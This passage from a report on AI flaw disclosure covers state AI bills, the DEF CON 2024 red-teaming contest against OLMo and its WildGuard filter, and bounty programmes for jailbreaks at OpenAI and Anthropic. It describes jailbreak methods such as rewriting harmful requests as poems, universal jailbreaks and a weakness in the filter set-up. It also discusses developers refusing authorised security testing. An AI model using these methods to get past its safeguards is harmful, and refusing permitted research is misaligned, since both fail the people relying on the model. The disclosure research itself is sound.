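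The bills typically require developers to assess and reduce the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe, in most cases including a major cyberattack. A cautious developer might respond by refusing more requests that resemble hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user has permission. The wording varies in ways that could affect researchers:

| Bill or law | Cyberattacks it covers | An authorised security test |
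|---|---|---|
| Michigan bill | Any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | The bill doesn't distinguish it from a crime |
| California law and similar ones | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Outside if a person directs it, but an automated scan could be inside |
| Connecticut law | As in California, but only if the access is unauthorised | Outside the definition |

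The link to ordinary research is indirect. Michigan's bill, like California's law, covers only catastrophes. Its threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far beyond the effects of any normal security test. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* argues that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory cause such a disaster, but presents this as an inference. It also acknowledges that AI companies refused requests for offensive hacking before anyone drafted the bills.

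Even Connecticut's definition wouldn't oblige a chatbot to help Ana. A developer would still need a way to check that Farebox had authorised her scan, since an attacker could make the same claim. Refusals may keep some careful finders from completing their work, although curl's experience in 2026 shows that people still use AI to find flaws. Counting the reports received doesn't show how many finders were stopped.

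### An open contest for AI flaws

In August 2024, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted an unusually well-documented attempt to crowdsource reports of AI flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how attendees looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that ran with a separate filter called WildGuard. The organisers had deliberately included claims in the model's documentation that the model couldn't meet. To win money, participants had to show that the documentation was wrong in a way that mattered.

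Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes. The judges returned most of them at the first stage of review, usually because the reports showed one example of a known weakness instead of a systematic flaw. Participants could improve a report and resubmit it.

The paper doesn't give the number of reports the judges accepted, but the payments can be used to estimate a range. The standard awards were $50 and $500. One security engineer earned $2,350, which is consistent with two awards of $500, seven of $50 and a $1,000 bonus. If everyone else received only standard awards, the remaining $5,050 paid for between 11 and 101 reports. With the engineer's nine, that makes 20 to 110 accepted reports, or 10–55% of those submitted. Even a precise figure would be a poor guide to other channels, because the exaggerated claims made flaws easier to find.

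Much of the disagreement was over what a single bad answer proves. The security engineer at first submitted individual prompts that got past the filter, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. In ordinary security work, one successful break-in is usually enough to prove a flaw. But suppose that, according to its documentation, the filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request getting through doesn't contradict that figure, because about one in 20 is expected to. If a finder rewrites 100 harmful requests as poems and 20 get through, the figure almost certainly doesn't hold for poems. A filter that stopped 95% of them would let 20 or more through in fewer than one in a million such tests.

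During the first day, the judges introduced the $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 award for systematic flaws. The smaller award encouraged people to continue, but it also brought in jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce, and paying for 200 of them would have used up the whole prize fund. At the end of the day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several conversations with the judges he produced the systematic evidence they wanted and won the bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend some recognition for single examples, with limits.

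Some features of the contest probably improved the reports. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts that the filter had blocked. Staff and volunteers helped participants with their reports. Most of the accepted reports came through a simple web interface, which the organisers had planned as a warm-up for a more technical route. A company that publishes a form and answers by email would have trouble giving thousands of strangers the same help.

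The reports were also useful in ways that the share of valid reports doesn't measure. While checking them, the judges found that the event's set-up was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the answer outright. The organisers hadn't told participants how WildGuard and OLMo worked together, so participants would have struggled to diagnose this themselves.

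Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. In response, the organisers changed the documentation to say that people shouldn't use the model for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to reduce harm among responsible users. The change resolves the contradiction the report exposed, but someone who never reads the documentation will still get the same bad advice. If AI developers count such changes as fixes, a high rate of fixed flaws may not mean that their models have become much safer.

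### What the AI companies' bounties have produced

AI companies have published less detail about their own programmes. The table separates programmes that anyone could join from those that selected their participants, because the selective ones provide little evidence about the effect of a visible channel.

| Programme | Who could take part | Results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, April 2023 to March 2026 | Anyone | 409 vulnerabilities rewarded |
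| OpenAI safety bounty, from March 2026 | Anyone | None given at launch |
| OpenAI biology bounties, from July 2025 | Selected applicants | None given at the July 2026 renewal |
| Anthropic jailbreak test, 2024 | Invited testers | 183 participants, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic jailbreak challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | 339 participants, four completed it, $55,000 paid |

OpenAI's security bounty is rewarding submissions at a faster rate. It had rewarded 209 by late March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is 200 in the latest 12 months, compared with about 105 a year until then. OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000 at the start of those 12 months, but this may not be the reason for the increase,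 because AI tools for finding flaws also spread in 2025 and the company's products changed. Neither article gives the total number of reports, so the share that were valid is unknown. The figures are also of little use for judging jailbreak reports, which this bounty doesn't cover.

Anthropic's two jailbreak tests allow a rough comparison between a private programme and a public one. In the private test, 183 people tried to find a single method that would get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. Anthropic then opened a similar challenge to everyone for about a week. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A larger and more varied crowd may have helped, but the difference could easily be chance. If each person in the private test had the same 1.2% chance of success (4/339), there would be an 11% chance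 that all 183 would fail. Anthropic also changed the filter protecting the model between the tests so that it refused fewer harmless questions, which may have made it easier to beat.

OpenAI's biology bounties also reward universal jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later version into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won, so it may have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find or because it wanted more people to look.

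Company figures also miss flaws that people publish without reporting them to the company. Longpre and colleagues write that many jailbreaks end up on social media, partly because reporting channels are confusing. A drop in reports could therefore mean that a company's model has improved or that people have stopped reporting the flaws they find.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. If Sridhar and Ng's elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 held for such a large change, a 300% increase in rewards would bring in 30–60% more valid reports. OpenAI also introduced a bonus for high-quality reports, larger bonuses for loyal participants and short campaigns for new features. Because it made these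 changes together, it can't tell which of them worked from the number of reports alone. Monthly counts of reports that qualify for the quality bonus would at least show whether quality is improving.
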